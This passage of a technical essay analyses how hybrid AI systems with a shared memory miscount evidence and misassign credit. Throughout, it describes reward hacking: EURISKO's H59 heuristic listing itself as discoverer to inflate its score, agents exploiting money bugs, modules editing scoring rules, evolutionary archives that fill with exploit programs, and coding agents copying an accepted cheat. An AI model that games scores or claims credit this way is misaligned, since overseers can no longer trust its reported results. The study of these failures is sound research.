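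Where shortcuts remain, a system can still show which concepts are uncertain. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains five to ten networks that all fit the answers but are pushed to interpret the concepts differently. The networks give the same labels to concepts that the rules determine and different labels to the rest, so their average is uncertain where a shortcut is possible. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and it helps only if later modules use the uncertainty. The warehouse planner's stacking rule ignores it, because the rule checks only whether a label's score is above 0.5.

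### What happens when other modules reuse the concept

A shortcut does little harm in a system with one task because, as Marconato and colleagues note, it affects neither the accuracy of the answers nor their agreement with the rules. The harm comes when someone reuses the concept for another task. In their example, the car's network is reused in an ambulance, whose rules let it cross red lights in an emergency. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then cause the ambulance to drive on with people in the road.

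This kind of reuse is routine in a shared store. Suppose the warehouse owner adds a second label, "leaky", for goods such as shampoo. The rule is that fragile or leaky goods go in the top layer. To save work, the owner trains the neural module for both labels on packing records, which show only which goods the staff put there. The network learns to label mugs leaky and shampoo fragile, and it still predicts the top layer perfectly.

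Then the owner adds a rule for busy days: leaky goods may go at the bottom of the crate if they are in a sealed bag. The inference module correctly concludes that bagged mugs may go at the bottom. The rule about heavy goods covers only fragile items, so it doesn't protect the mugs, and the search module puts toolboxes on top of them.

The goal can go wrong in the same way. If its entry in the store reads "no fragile item may arrive broken", the planner now protects the shampoo. Nobody has edited the goal, and the packing plan would pass a formal check against it. Marconato and colleagues make the same point about formal verification in general. In their example, a proof that a car always stops for pedestrians is only as reliable as the network's concept of a pedestrian.

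Retraining can also change what a label means without changing the rules that use it. Suppose the inference module has learned from delivery records that "fragile" goods survive loads of up to 5 kilograms. That was true when the network applied the label to shampoo. In March, the owner notices the swap and corrects it by retraining the network on a few labelled mugs. The network now labels mugs as fragile, but the stored rule still allows 5-kilogram loads on them. Recording which version of the network wrote each label would expose the mismatch, though someone would still have to decide which rules to withdraw.

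There is less direct evidence for these effects than the examples suggest. The ambulance is an illustration, as is the car whose network learns about stop signs and merges them with its corrupted concept of a red light. But Marconato and colleagues also cite experiments in which neuro-symbolic predictors struggled to learn a series of tasks because of shortcuts. In work on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, they describe an agent that had to collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. It earned the reward in either order, so it could confuse the two names without doing any worse. The confusion could cause harm only when the agent carried the concepts over to other tasks.

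Sharing can also remove shortcuts if the network trains on several tasks, because a wrong concept must then satisfy the rules of all of them. Marconato and colleagues show that training a network on both the sum and the product of two digits can rule out every reading except the intended one, even where the sum alone allows several. Sharing could do the same for the planner. Mugs break and shampoo leaks, so a network that also trained on damage reports would soon have to tell them apart. But this works only if the other tasks' errors reach the network during training. A module that only reads the label and acts on it adds no constraint.

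These results also assume that people write the rules and the rules stay fixed. Hyperon's modules can write rules as well as concepts, and a system that learns both can get both wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues report that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that labelling the concepts does not reliably lead a system to the correct rules. The counts above therefore probably understate the problem for a full hybrid system.

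### One memory, several readers

Even a well-grounded entry can mean different things to different readers. OmegaClaw keeps its memory when an operator switches it to another language model. Given a note that a deadline has moved provided the client signs off, one model may interpret it to mean that the client has signed off, and another that approval is still pending.

Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, tried to reduce such differences by rewriting memories before storing them. They compared the raw text of 176 invented memories with two rewritten forms. One spelled out conditions and dates, and the other also recorded any emotion in a separate field. Models from three families then answered questions about the memories. Rewriting had no significant effect on how far the models agreed about facts. The version with the emotion field raised their agreement about emotion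 by 0.050 (p = 0.010), but this is not significant after the usual correction for the study's six comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.0083.

This result is weak evidence of how often models disagree, because the experiment tested a remedy. Vadnere and Lonarkar also cite MemCollab, a system whose developers found that agents performed worse when they reused memories unchanged from agents built on a different model. The modules of a hybrid system differ from one another much more than these agents, which were all language models. For example, the planner's stacking rule treats fragility labels of 0.55 and 0.92 the same, while a search program that ranks goods by fragility treats them very differently.

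Rewriting each memory once, as it enters the store, would give every reader the same text. But as Vadnere and Lonarkar acknowledge, that text can still be wrong. If the rewriting model misinterprets the note about the deadline, every later reader receives the same mistake.

### One observation, counted four times

A claim can also gain confidence on its way round the store without any new evidence. Take the glass vase whose supplier photographed only its cardboard box, and suppose the planner starts with even odds on whether it is sturdy. Such photographs are three times as common for sturdy goods as for fragile ones. This figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

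odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that the vase is sturdy move from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, so this time the neural module writes a fragility label of 0.25. Because this is below 0.5, the inference module concludes that the vase may carry heavy goods and stores this as a plain statement. At the weekend, the network trains on the statements in the store. It has learned that goods which may carry a load are usually sturdy, so it treats the new statement as further evidence, again with a likelihood ratio of 3. The next label is closer to 0, the inference module reaches the same conclusion, and the cycle repeats.

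| Times the photograph counts | Odds that the vase is sturdy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

Only the first row is correct. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid when each piece of evidence is independent of the others, given the truth about the vase. Here the photograph alone led to the statement about heavy loads, and it would have done so whether or not the vase was sturdy. Once the system has taken the photograph into account, the statement's likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds should stay at 3:1.

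The error matters most for fragile goods. If 100 products reach the store on evidence like this, about 25 of them are fragile, but a confidence of 98.8% implies that only about one is. The false confidence also makes later evidence less likely to change the planner's decision. Suppose the supplier adds the word "hand-blown", which is three times as common for fragile goods. If the earlier evidence was counted once, the odds that the vase is sturdy return to 1:1, and the planner should treat the vase with care. If that evidence was counted four times, the odds fall only from 81:1 to 27:1, and the planner still assigns a 96.4% probability that the vase can bear a toolbox.

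The table shows the worst case, in which every pass counts in full. Confidence rises because the stacking rule turns an uncertain label into an unqualified statement, which training then treats as fact. It would not rise if the inference module kept the 75% attached to its conclusion and the network learned to reproduce that figure. How quickly a real network would become overconfident depends on how it is trained, and nobody seems to have measured this in a full hybrid system.

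Abductive learning, an existing method, passes a network's output through logic and trains the network on the result. Suppose the network is given images of a 3 and a 2, along with their sum, 5, and reads them as 3 and 4. The logic module looks for the nearest reading that fits the sum, and the network then trains on that reading as if it were the truth. The readings (3, 2) and (1, 4) are equally near, since each changes one digit. If the method picks (1, 4), the network learns to misread both images. Marconato and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that this step recovers the true concepts, though they also cite a proof that a suitable measure of "nearest" lowers the risk of shortcuts. Unlike the warehouse loop, abductive learning has the safeguard that every correction must agree with a sum supplied from outside.

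### Keeping track of evidence

Designers of logical systems have known about double counting for decades. Non-Axiomatic Logic, one of the two logics that OmegaClaw can use, provides one answer. Its inventor, Pei Wang, was on the team that built Novamente, an ancestor of Hyperon. Goertzel and colleagues recount that Novamente already aimed to combine this style of reasoning with evolutionary program learning around a single store.

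In this logic, every observation gets a serial number, and every conclusion carries an evidential base, the set of serial numbers of the observations and rules behind it. Confidence is w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence and k is usually 1, so one observation gives a confidence of 0.5 and four give 0.8. When two entries support the same claim, the system adds up their evidence only if their bases have no number in common. If the bases overlap, it keeps the better-supported entry and doesn't add the other's evidence.

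PLN, Hyperon's inference module, can use a similar list called an inference trail. The trail records the statements used to calculate a conclusion's probability. If "the vase is sturdy" is in the trail of "the vase may carry heavy goods", PLN will not use the second statement as evidence for the first. Both kinds of list take up memory, and practical systems limit their length, so the systems miss some overlapping evidence in long chains of reasoning.

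This works well within the logic. Say the photograph is observation 17 and the stacking rule is number 4. "The vase is sturdy" has the base {17}, and "the vase may carry heavy goods" has the base {4, 17}. If the inference module reasons back from the second statement to the first, it does not count the photograph again, because both bases contain 17.

The protection fails when the claim passes through the neural module. Training turns the claim into tiny changes to thousands of weights, on top of the changes from every other example, so the network's next label has no list of sources. The store records that label as a new observation, say number 52. The bases {17} and {52} don't overlap, so the logic combines their evidence and raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.67. This follows the logic's rules, but the bases no longer show where the evidence came from.

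A cautious designer could give every label a base that contains all the network's training data. This would stop the double counting, but it would also block much legitimate evidence. If the supplier sent a new photograph that showed the glass, the network's judgment of it would also carry the number 17, so the logic would not combine it with the existing evidence. The designer could instead keep all derived statements out of the training data, but this would reduce the synergy somewhat.

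The problem is easier to solve when a language model reads the store without training on it, as in OmegaClaw. The model may write a stored conclusion back in different words, and the new entry will look like new evidence. But the program supplies the few entries that the model reads, so it could attach their evidential bases to whatever the model writes. This would be too cautious, since the model rarely uses everything it reads, but the list of evidence would be short enough to be useful.

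Double counting can also undo the protection against shortcuts. Suppose five networks vote on whether mugs are fragile or leaky, and three vote "fragile". The average label is 0.6, which reflects an open question. The stacking rule turns this into a flat statement that mugs are fragile. If all five networks then train on that statement, the other two will tend to switch to "fragile", and the label will rise towards 1 without any new evidence about mugs.

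### Agent memories that treat claims as evidence

Agents built on language models have a cruder version of the same problem, because many of them store everything as plain text. A user's words, the agent's summary of them and a conclusion the agent drew later can all be stored together in the same format. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent then loses track of what it observed and what it inferred. It may also treat several mentions of one thing as separate things. In their example, a user asks how many screenplays Joanna has written, and the agent counts the same script again at each stage of its progress.

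The Memir system stores three kinds of entry separately. It keeps the exact words of the conversation as evidence, and names, dates and topics as search cues. Only the third kind, the claim, can serve as a fact in an answer, and every claim must link to the words that support it. When a search finds a cue or a quotation, the system follows the links to the relevant claims and passes those on with their sources.

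Jin and colleagues tested Memir on 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, with a language model grading the answers. Memir averaged 48.26 out of 100, against 40.68 for the best of five other memory systems. Some of its largest gains came where confusion about sources should do the most harm. On questions the agent should decline to answer because the memory holds too little information, Memir scored 37.5 and the best rival scored 25.0. On resolving contradictions, Memir scored 32.3 and the best rival scored 20.6. On a second benchmark, however, the grader preferred several rivals on questions that require combining facts from different places.

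These scores measure the quality of answers, so they show only indirectly how often agents mistake claims for evidence. Memir's rule is also weaker than an evidential base. It requires each claim to cite some words from the conversation, but a language model writes the claim, which may go beyond what those words support. Two claims can also cite the same sentence, and the rule does not stop a later module from counting them as separate support. In the warehouse, Memir's rule would require the label "sturdy" to cite the photograph of the box. Detecting that the next three labels cite the same photograph would still require something like Non-Axiomatic Logic's serial numbers, and that works only as long as the network preserves the links.

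## Which part gets the credit, and can it be gained without doing the work?

Confidence in a statement in a shared store can rise without any new evidence, and a rule can gain credit for results it did not help produce. The best-known case comes from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, war games and chip design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Every heuristic had a score between 0 and 1000, called its Worth, and other things being equal, the program ran heuristics with a higher Worth first.

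Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He was excited, but could not at first see what made it so good. After watching it run, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This trick depended on how EURISKO stored things. Each heuristic, concept and conjecture was an entry made up of named fields. One field held the entry's Worth, and another listed the person or heuristic that had created it. Heuristics were entries that could act on other entries, so one could arise that edited the lists of discoverers. The list was an ordinary field, so nothing checked the names on it. The program computed a heuristic's Worth partly from its discoveries, so a heuristic falsely listed as a discoverer received a high Worth. H59 would have gained nothing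 if any of these conditions had been missing.

H59 did not need to change its own Worth directly, because EURISKO's normal evaluation raised it. Locking the scores alone would therefore not have stopped it. Lenat found this kind of trick very hard to prevent, because heuristics could also rewrite any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to where heuristics could not modify it.

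Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was machine-made itself, and it happened to be one of the first that the program deleted. If it had come later in the queue, it could have removed every useful heuristic that EURISKO had found.

Even without tricks, EURISKO could blame the right entry for the wrong reason. In a war game about fleets of spaceships, it lowered the Worth of energy guns because ships that carried them kept losing. They lost because armour had become thick enough to stop the guns. The program instead blamed the guns' short range, and stored a general rule against having many short-range weapons. Lenat thinks the rule is a good one, but the battles did not support it.

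EURISKO had rules and a form of mutation working on one store, but no neural network. Lenat's account of H59 is a short anecdote about one program. It shows that a rule like H59 can arise by accident in a store where rules, authorship and scores are all writable, but not how often this happens. Hyperon's designers want their store to be writable in the same way.

### Paying backwards along a chain

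Even if authorship is honest, a good result may depend on several steps, and the reward directly follows only the last one. John Holland, who invented the genetic algorithm, worked on this problem in learning classifier systems, whose history Bull traces in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014). A classifier system is a population of if-then rules that react to messages on a common list and post new ones there. Each rule has a strength, and evolution breeds new rules from the strong ones, so crediting the wrong rules leads to breeding from them. These systems therefore have a shared memory and an evolutionary module, though usually no neural network.

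Holland's method, the bucket brigade, takes its name from a line of people passing water to a fire. Rules whose conditions match the current messages compete by bidding, and the winners pay their bids to the rules whose messages made it possible for them to act. In the version that Holland sets out in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), the bid of rule C at time t is

b(C, t) = c × r(C) × s(C, t)

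where s is the rule's strength, r is how specific its condition is, and c is a small constant such as 1/8. If C wins, its strength becomes

s(C, t+1) = s(C, t) − b(C, t) + bids received from the rules that act next + any reward from outside

For example, suppose three packing rules always act in order. The first picks a crate of the right size, the second puts the heavy goods at the bottom, and the third closes the lid. The customer pays 50 for an intact delivery, and the third rule receives the payment. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. On the first delivery, the lid rule gives up 10 and receives 50, so its strength rises to 140. The other two each give up 10 and receive 10. On the second delivery, the lid rule's bid of 14 goes to the heavy-goods rule, which gives up 10 and so gains 4.

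| Deliveries | Crate rule | Heavy-goods rule | Lid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 27 | 306 | 407 | 477 |
| Long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

No rule needs a record of the whole sequence, since strength passes only between neighbouring rules, but it takes time to reach the earlier ones. The lid rule gets halfway to its final strength after 7 deliveries, the heavy-goods rule after 17 and the crate rule after 27. If evolution breeds from the strongest rules after three deliveries, it will mostly produce variants of the lid rule.

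The final strengths are equal, and Grefenstette proves in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (1988) that this holds for any chain once the payments have settled. A strength of 500 therefore shows that a rule belongs to a chain that ends in a payment of 50, but not which rule did the difficult part.

Holland also considers whether a rule could "parasitize" the next one by sending the right message without doing the work. In the warehouse, such a rule would post "heavy goods at the bottom" without moving anything. If the lid rule also checks the crate, it will not act when a toolbox is on top of the mugs. The parasitic rule has then paid its bid and gets nothing back, and after enough such losses it can no longer compete.

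This defence works only if the next module can check the world as well as the message. The planner's inference module cannot, because it reads fragility labels and does not observe the goods, so it would reward false labels and true ones equally. The defence also weakens when an honest rule and a parasite post the same message at the same time, a case that Holland mentions but leaves aside. His formula splits the bid equally among the senders, so the honest heavy-goods rule would receive 25 per delivery instead of 50, and its strength would settle at 250.

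Grefenstette found that the bucket brigade can also strengthen a rule that never leads to a reward. In a small artificial task, one rule received a reward of 1000 when it acted in one state and 0 when it acted in another. An earlier rule always led to the second state, and so to a reward of 0. Its strength after 1000 runs was still 644, because the rule that acted next was strong from its rewards in the first state. The system often chose the earlier rule over an alternative that reliably led to a reward of 300.

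Grefenstette compared this with a simpler "profit-sharing plan", in which the system records every rule that acted, waits for the outside reward, and then gives each rule a share based on that reward alone. Under this plan, the misleading rule's strength fell to 4, and the average reward rose from 526 to 628 out of a possible 650. But someone must decide when an episode begins and ends, and Grefenstette warns that the plan may not work well when several rules act at once. In a hybrid system, the neural, inference and search modules can all be changing the store while a crate is on its way to the customer.

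The two measures can also work together. Grefenstette's system RUDI used profit sharing to choose which rule should act, and bucket-brigade strengths to find rules that belonged together, so that evolution would pass them on as a group. On a harder artificial task with a maximum reward of 1000, its final rule sets averaged 943, compared with 791 without the grouping. A single Worth score like EURISKO's can't record both how useful a rule is and which other rules it works with.

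### One good case that pays for many bad ones

A rule can also be strong in a situation where it is wrong because it earns a lot in another. Suppose the rule "fill every gap with heavy goods" earns 1000 on crates of tinned food, where it is right, and 0 on crates of mugs, where it breaks them all. If the two kinds of crate are equally common, the rule averages 500. The correct rule for mugs, "leave the top clear", earns only 100 because mug orders are small. When a crate of mugs arrives, the system compares 500 with 100 and fills the gaps. The correct rule seldom acts, and evolution breeds new rules from the wrong one.

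Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls such rules "strong overgeneral" and traces them to uneven rewards. If tins also earned a reward of 100, the overgeneral rule would average 50 and lose to the correct one. Uneven rewards are hard to avoid. Kovacs notes that even when the task gives equal rewards, the states in any non-trivial sequence of actions differ greatly in value. For example, a nearly packed crate is worth more than an empty one.

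Stewart Wilson's answer, in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995), was to separate what a rule earns from how evolution judges it. In Wilson's system, XCS, each rule predicts its reward, and its fitness for breeding depends on how accurate that prediction is. With a prediction p, an average error ε, a reward R and a learning rate β, XCS updates a rule like this:

ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε)
p ← p + β(R − p)

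A rule whose error ε is below a threshold ε₀ counts as fully accurate. Above the threshold, accuracy falls in proportion to (ε₀/ε) raised to some power. XCS then divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all rules that match the same situation and recommend the same action, and moves the rule's fitness towards the result.

The careless packing rule predicts about 500 and is wrong by about 500 every time. With a threshold of 10 and a power of 5, its accuracy is around three billionths. Two narrower rules are more accurate: one predicts that filling the gaps earns 1000 with tins, and the other that it earns 0 with mugs. XCS keeps the second rule, although it never earns anything, because its prediction is right. When mugs arrive, the system predicts 0 for filling the gaps and 100 for leaving the top clear, so it leaves the top clear.

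Rating rules by accuracy also has weaknesses. Kovacs shows how to design tasks in which overgeneral rules do well even in XCS, by making rewards noisier in some situations than in others. A correct rule for goods that sometimes break at random will have a large error, which XCS can't distinguish from the error of a bad rule. XCS also doesn't check whether the recorded reward is correct. If a rule could write its own reward into the store, as a more extreme version of H59 might have done, it would predict that reward perfectly and XCS would rate it as fully accurate.

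Some evidence also favors keeping fitness based on reward. *ZCS Redux* (Bull and Hurst, 2002) studied ZCS, an earlier and simpler system of Wilson's in which rules that act together split the reward. Because of this sharing, rules accumulate in a profitable situation until each one's share is no better than elsewhere. In the paper's mathematical model, an overgeneral rule earned 3000 in one state and 8 in another, averaging 1504, while the correct rule for the second state earned 1000. Correct rules survived in both states when the reward was shared, but without sharing, the rule that earned the 3000 took over the whole population and left no rules for the second state.

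The result depended on how quickly strengths changed. When Bull and Hurst raised the 8 to 800, the model still settled on correct rules if each new reward moved a strength a fifth of the way toward that reward, but it failed if the fraction was four fifths. The same credit scheme can be safe or unsafe depending on this fraction, and in a hybrid system the fraction would have to suit modules that change at very different rates.

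### A market with owners

Eric Baum thought the bucket brigade was a good idea with a badly designed economy. In a classifier system, many rules are active at once and share the reward, so a rule can profit simply by being active when the reward arrives. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which nobody owns a shared resource and each user gains by taking more than is good for the group. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) puts EURISKO in the same category as classifier systems because nothing in it enforced property rights.

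Their alternative, the Hayek machine, is a population of small programs, or agents, that use money to buy control from one another. Baum had described the first version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. At every step, each agent simulates its actions, computes a value for the resulting state, and bids that value, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its changes to the world, and collects any reward until another agent buys control. An agent with plenty of money creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy starting capital, and takes a share of its profits. Agents that lose money disappear.

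An example with three agents shows why this ties profit to useful work. The agents buy control in turn for 30, 40 and 45, and the last one earns a reward of 50.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 40 from the second agent | 10 |
| Second | 40 | 45 from the third agent | 5 |
| Third | 45 | 50 from the world | 5 |

The payments between agents cancel out, so total profit is the reward minus the first bid, 50 − 30 = 20. If no agent accepts a losing trade, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. To get credit for a success, an agent like H59 would have to buy control just before the reward instead of simply adding its name, and competing bids would push the price up towards 50.

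This argument holds only if everything has an owner, every sale is voluntary, and trades conserve money. If a bug added 1 to every payment a seller receives, two agents could make 1000 between them just by selling control back and forth 1000 times, with no reward from the world.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on Blocks World, a puzzle in which a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. The machine received a reward only if it declared a correct stack finished. Its best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high, using a built-in function that counted the blocks already in the right place. Without that function, it could handle stacks of about 50 blocks. The other methods they tried could handle at most eight blocks, even with the function. The machine also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, and across several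 runs it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in a commercial sliding-car game. On the largest stacking problems, hundreds of agents acted in sequence for a single reward at the end, whereas classifier systems had rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

The control experiments are the more useful evidence. When a random draw weighted by the bids replaced the highest-bid rule, an agent could no longer keep control by outbidding its rivals, and the machine never solved problems of more than six blocks or made any progress on the cube. When money could enter the system without work, sometimes because of bugs, the agents evolved to exploit this and stopped solving problems. When a tax on computation was too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

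A market of this kind can also drive out a rule that people want to keep. Baum and Durdanovic point out that a chain is stable only if each agent's successor bids more on average than the agent paid. Human programmers tend to do the reverse and give important rules high bids so that those rules act first. Suppose the warehouse owner adds a safety check that bids 40 before every crate, and the packing agent after it bids 30. The check loses 10 per crate, so if it starts with 200, it goes bankrupt after 20 crates. It would survive only if later agents paid more for a checked crate, and they would do that only if breakages lowered someone's income.

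Hayek's rules fit a shared store poorly in two ways. First, only one agent owned the world at a time, so it was always clear whom to pay, but a hybrid system's modules work in parallel. Second, a fragility label is information, which any number of modules can read without using it up, and Baum and Durdanovic say they had not worked out how agents could buy and sell information. Their agents also could not edit their account balances, which the surrounding program kept. If those balances were ordinary entries in the store, an agent could raise its own instead of earning money through trade.

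### Attention as money

Hyperon's attention system, ECAN, applies the money idea to Atoms using two currencies. Short-term importance mainly affects what the modules work on next, and long-term importance mainly affects what is kept in memory. In the version built for the original OpenCog, an Atom earned wages when it was useful to a process and paid rent while it stayed in the attentional focus. Importance also spreads along links.

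ECAN therefore values an entry differently from Hayek, where an agent has to risk its own money on the claim that it can improve the world. In ECAN, an Atom can receive importance because of its position in the network. Suppose a goal Atom divides 20 units of importance equally among the Atoms linked to it. With four links, each neighbour gets 5. If the search module then links six of its own programs to the goal, each of the ten neighbours gets 2, and the search module's programs collect 12 of the 20 units without having packed any crates.

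Rent would gradually drain programs that nobody used, but an early advantage could last, because modules look first at what is in the focus and each use earns more wages. This is an argument from the design, and no experiment here shows how a running ECAN would behave. A designer could test it by adding useless links to a goal and recording how long the linked Atoms stay in the focus. Limiting who may create such links would help, but it would somewhat restrict the free exchange between modules that Hyperon's designers want.

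### Dividing a joint reward

Markets and attention values compute credit as the system runs. An engineer can also measure it afterwards by removing a part and seeing what changes. Write v(S) for the reward when only the modules in the set S are working, and N for the full set. Leave-one-out credit for module i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

Crediting each part with the reward lost when it is removed works badly when parts can replace each other. Suppose the planner gets fragility labels from both its neural module and a separate module that reads suppliers' notes, and either module is enough to secure a reward of 10. Removing one leaves the reward at 10, so each gets a credit of 10 − 10 = 0. Deleting every part with no credit would remove both modules and lose the reward.

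Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for cooperative games in 1953, avoid this by imagining that the parts join one at a time. Each part's credit is the average increase in reward when it joins, taken over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, n is the number of parts, and |S| is the size of S. The two label modules can join in two orders. In each order, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each module gets an average of 5.

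The methods also differ when both parts are essential. After EURISKO won a 1981 war-game tournament, Lenat wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone. Leave-one-out would credit each with the whole victory, for a total of two victories, while Shapley would credit each with half. Lenat's own estimate was 60% for himself and 40% for EURISKO, which weighs contributions that can't be compared from wins and losses alone. He had checked the results roughly every 12 hours of machine time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding those he liked, while the program supplied the unusual designs.

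Shapley values always add up to the full reward, but a module can still gain credit without doing more work. If the notes module installs an identical copy of itself, there are three interchangeable sources and each gets 3.33. The original and its copy together get 6.67, up from 5 for the original alone, and the neural module's share falls from 5 to 3.33 although its work hasn't changed. Copying is easy in a store where modules can create entries. An engineer can treat known copies as one part, but then also has to recognise copies that differ in a few irrelevant details.

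Neither method checks whether the reward is real. If honest packing earns 10 points and another module edits the scoring rule to add 40 points to every crate, the recorded reward is 50. Both methods then credit the module that edited the rule with 40 points, because they correctly measure its effect on a score that is wrong.

Calculating exact Shapley values can also take too many runs, because it requires the reward for every combination of parts. Three modules have 8 combinations, but 20 entries have more than a million. Engineers can instead estimate each part's average contribution from a random sample of the orders in which parts can be added. They must also decide what removing a module means. If they switch off the neural module for a day but leave its labels in the store, crates will go out as before and the network will seem useless. Even if they also remove the labels, any stacking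 statements that the inference module derived from them will remain.

Language-model agents add randomness, because the same agent can answer the same prompt differently. Vaid's 2026 experiments with teams of coding agents were designed to study cheating, but they also amount to leave-one-out tests of single entries in a shared file. Agents whose file held an accepted cheat had a cheating rate 90 percentage points higher than agents whose file held only honest work. That gap, measured over many runs, is the entry's share of the blame. At 68 runs per combination, the group size Vaid used in one comparison, testing all 8 combinations of three modules would take 544 runs.

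The "accepted" mark in that file also worked as a kind of credit, but it was badly designed because a cheat earned it as easily as legitimate code did. Unlike rules in the bucket brigade, agents gave up no credit when they copied the cheat, so the method kept its standing even when it proved worthless. Selection can spread such a method much further once it enters an evolutionary archive.

### Rewards that come late

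All of these methods become less reliable when modules learn at different speeds. The planner's search module tries new programs every hour, while its neural module retrains at weekends. Suppose program A scores 30 on Friday. Over the weekend the neural module's labels improve, and on Monday a new program, B, scores 36. The search module keeps B and credits it with a gain of 6. With Monday's labels, A would have scored 38, so B is worse by 2, but the better labels hide this.

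The faster module tends to get the credit in such cases because it has nearly always changed something recently. Scoring both programs against the same version of the store fixes this, but with a large archive it means rescoring thousands of old programs after every retraining. The search module could rescore only the programs it is about to compare, though it might already have discarded A.

Rewards can also arrive long after the entry that led to them. The neural module might label a glass ornament fragile in March, but nobody orders the ornament until December. By then the module has retrained about 39 times. If the ornament arrives intact, a simple credit scheme rewards the December version of the network, which may have contributed nothing to that label. If it breaks because a later version rated it less fragile, the March version may get part of the blame. To assign credit or blame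 to the right version, the system needs a record of which one wrote the entry that the packing program used.

Many schemes also give less credit to steps further from the reward. In the standard settings that Bull and Hurst list for ZCS, each step back multiplies the credit by 0.71, so a rule used ten steps before a reward of 1000 gets credit as if the reward had been about 33. This discounting helps a system prefer short routes to a goal, but it also makes early preparation look nearly worthless.

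An entry may be removed before its reward arrives. Holland's first classifier system, CS-1, made room for new rules by deleting old ones, and a rule's age went down only when it acted. Bull explains that this was meant to remove rules that rarely won. It would also remove seasonal rules, such as one about Christmas ornaments, by the summer. Hayek charged agents for computation instead of deleting them for their age, so a specialist that kept calculating bids without winning would slowly run out of money.

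Holland proposed a shortcut for assigning credit over long delays. A general rule such as "going home" stays active from the start of a plan until its end and receives part of the final reward. The next time the plan begins, it passes credit to the rule that started it. Credit then reaches the first step after one repetition instead of passing back through every step between. But the general rule gets credit for being active at the right moment, and Baum saw that free riders can exploit credit given on that basis. Grefenstette notes that classifier systems had struggled with chains of about eight steps unless people designed these bridging rules by hand. For the ornament, the equivalent would be an entry that stays open from the day the label appears until the customer confirms that the glass is whole.

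## What happens when evolutionary search finds a cheat and stores it?

An exploit is a program that scores well without doing the intended task. Because evolutionary search selects programs by score, it keeps exploits in its archive and builds later programs from them. Suppose the warehouse planner's search module produces a program that packs the same spoon 500 times, taking it out each time before packing it again. The scoring rule counts every repeat as another item packed, so this program scores 500 even though the customer receives only one spoon, while programs that do the intended task score about 40.

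### From one exploit to a full archive

A common way to choose parents is a tournament of two, in which the search draws two programs at random and copies the one with the higher score. Let p be the exploit's share of the archive. An honest program gets copied only if both draws are honest, which has a probability of (1 − p)². If the copies replace the whole archive in each generation and nothing mutates, the exploit's new share is

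p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

Each generation therefore squares the share of programs without the exploit. If one program in 100 has the exploit at the start, the share without it after seven generations is 0.99 to the power 128, or about 28%.

| Generation | Exploit's share of the archive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 8 | 92% |

These are averages, and a single exploit can disappear by luck. Filling an archive of 100 takes 200 draws, with a 13% chance that the exploit is never drawn. Always keeping the best program removes that risk. Mutation slows the takeover when it breaks copies of the exploit, but it also produces working variants. Larger tournaments speed up the takeover. With four programs in each, the exploit reaches 92% of the archive in four generations instead of eight.

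Tournament selection depends only on rank, so an exploit that scores 41 spreads as fast as one that scores 500, and the lower score looks much less suspicious. The spread is also easy to miss early on. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen programs in the third generation has a 45% chance of seeing no exploit, though reading the top-scoring program would reveal it.

### What program searches have stored

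The best measurements come from language-model-driven program search, which has no logic engine. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 searches to measure how many tokens each strategy used. The searches covered five tasks and three strategies, with 40 searches of 200 rounds for each pairing. The researchers also checked whether the winning programs had actually done the tasks.

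Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The top program scheduled only three of them and scored about 21,000, while the best programs that scheduled all 300 scored roughly 4,400. In the worst search, this exploit took over the archive, as expected from the arithmetic. The 69 best distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates got its score.

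Such takeovers were rare on this task, where an exploit won only 3 of 120 searches. When Oved and colleagues repeated the task with a different language model, they found no exploits among 118 winners. But people usually run many searches and keep the best result. If each search has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, and exploits outscore every legitimate program, then the best of 40 searches is an exploit about 64% of the time. On a third task, serving requests to language models, 22 of 120 searches ended with a program that failed the coverage check. One such program answered only 2% of its requests.

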